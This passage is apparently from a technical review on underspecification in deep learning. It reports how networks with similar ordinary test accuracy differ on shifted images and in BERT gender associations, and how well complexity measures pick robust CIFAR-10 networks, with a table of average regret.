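The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50s was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which networks did best on altered images, and accuracy on one kind of alteration poorly predicted accuracy on the others. The small differences between networks on ordinary photographs were about what random errors would produce, but the differences on ObjectNet were larger than that, so some networks were better there.

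D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in practical applications. Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera they hadn't seen in training than on images from familiar types. The researchers also trained 100 copies of BERT-large to rate how similar two sentences are. The copies did about equally well on the ordinary test, but they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies.

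Most of these networks may not fit their training data perfectly. McCoy and colleagues don't report training accuracies, and their three passes through the training data may have been too few to fit every label. D'Amour and colleagues select their deep networks for similar held-out accuracy rather than for perfect training accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way usually still misclassifies some training images.

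D'Amour and colleagues show that regression models that fit their training data exactly can still respond differently to shifted inputs. In the models they analyse, the first layer has random weights that stay fixed, and training finds the minimum-norm solution for the second layer. When the models are very large, two independent draws of the first layer give the same test error. But a slight shift of all test inputs in a particular direction can roughly triple the first model's error while hardly affecting the second's.

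The 2026 study of certified robustness mentioned earlier had a comparable result, with 83 points between the best and worst of ten seeds. BERT is tiny compared with current language models, so the spread between copies of a current model could be quite different.

### Complexity measures on altered images

A complexity measure might identify the networks that handle altered images best if ordinary test accuracy can't. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues tested this in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), using three types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They computed each measure from the original training images, then compared it with the drop in accuracy from those images to corrupted or perturbed test images.

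Each measure's score is the averaged rank correlation described earlier. Most families of measures scored weakly on average. Measures of sharpness averaged between $-0.02$ and $0.13$ on clean test images, depending on the architecture, and between $0.03$ and $0.17$ on corrupted ones. Measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy on the training images did best in one architecture, where their average score rose from $-0.02$ on clean images to $0.36$ on corrupted ones. In the other two architectures, their average stayed below $0.1$.

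These scores are hard to compare with the earlier test of 40 measures. That test stopped all networks at about the same training loss, whereas Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs, so some may have fitted the data better than others. On corrupted images, many of their measures were also no better than chance at predicting the effect of changing the learning rate.

A second experiment is closer to a comparison of perfect fits. It includes only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, which means that they misclassify at most 1.4 percent of their training images. From each of 26 groups of such networks, a measure picks one, and its regret is

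$$\frac{\text{gap of the chosen network}-\text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap}-\text{smallest gap}}$$

where the gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images. A regret of 0 is the best possible choice and 1 the worst. Since all these networks have almost the same training accuracy, a small gap here means nearly the same thing as high accuracy on altered images.

| Network chosen by | Average regret |
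|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by distance from initialisation | 0.132 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to changes in the input | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 |
| Training loss | 0.195 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 |

The two best measures need no validation images, while validation accuracy used 10,000 labelled ones. Their lead over validation accuracy is well within the uncertainty, so they may be no better, but all three clearly beat a random choice. Validation loss did not, and a likely reason is that it also depends on the size of the scores.

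Nakai and colleagues chose the loss threshold after the fact, and some of their comparisons between groups of measures changed when they removed it. Their results cover only small convolutional networks and artificially altered CIFAR-10 images. They recommend checking a measure on the kind of altered input one expects before using that measure to choose a network.
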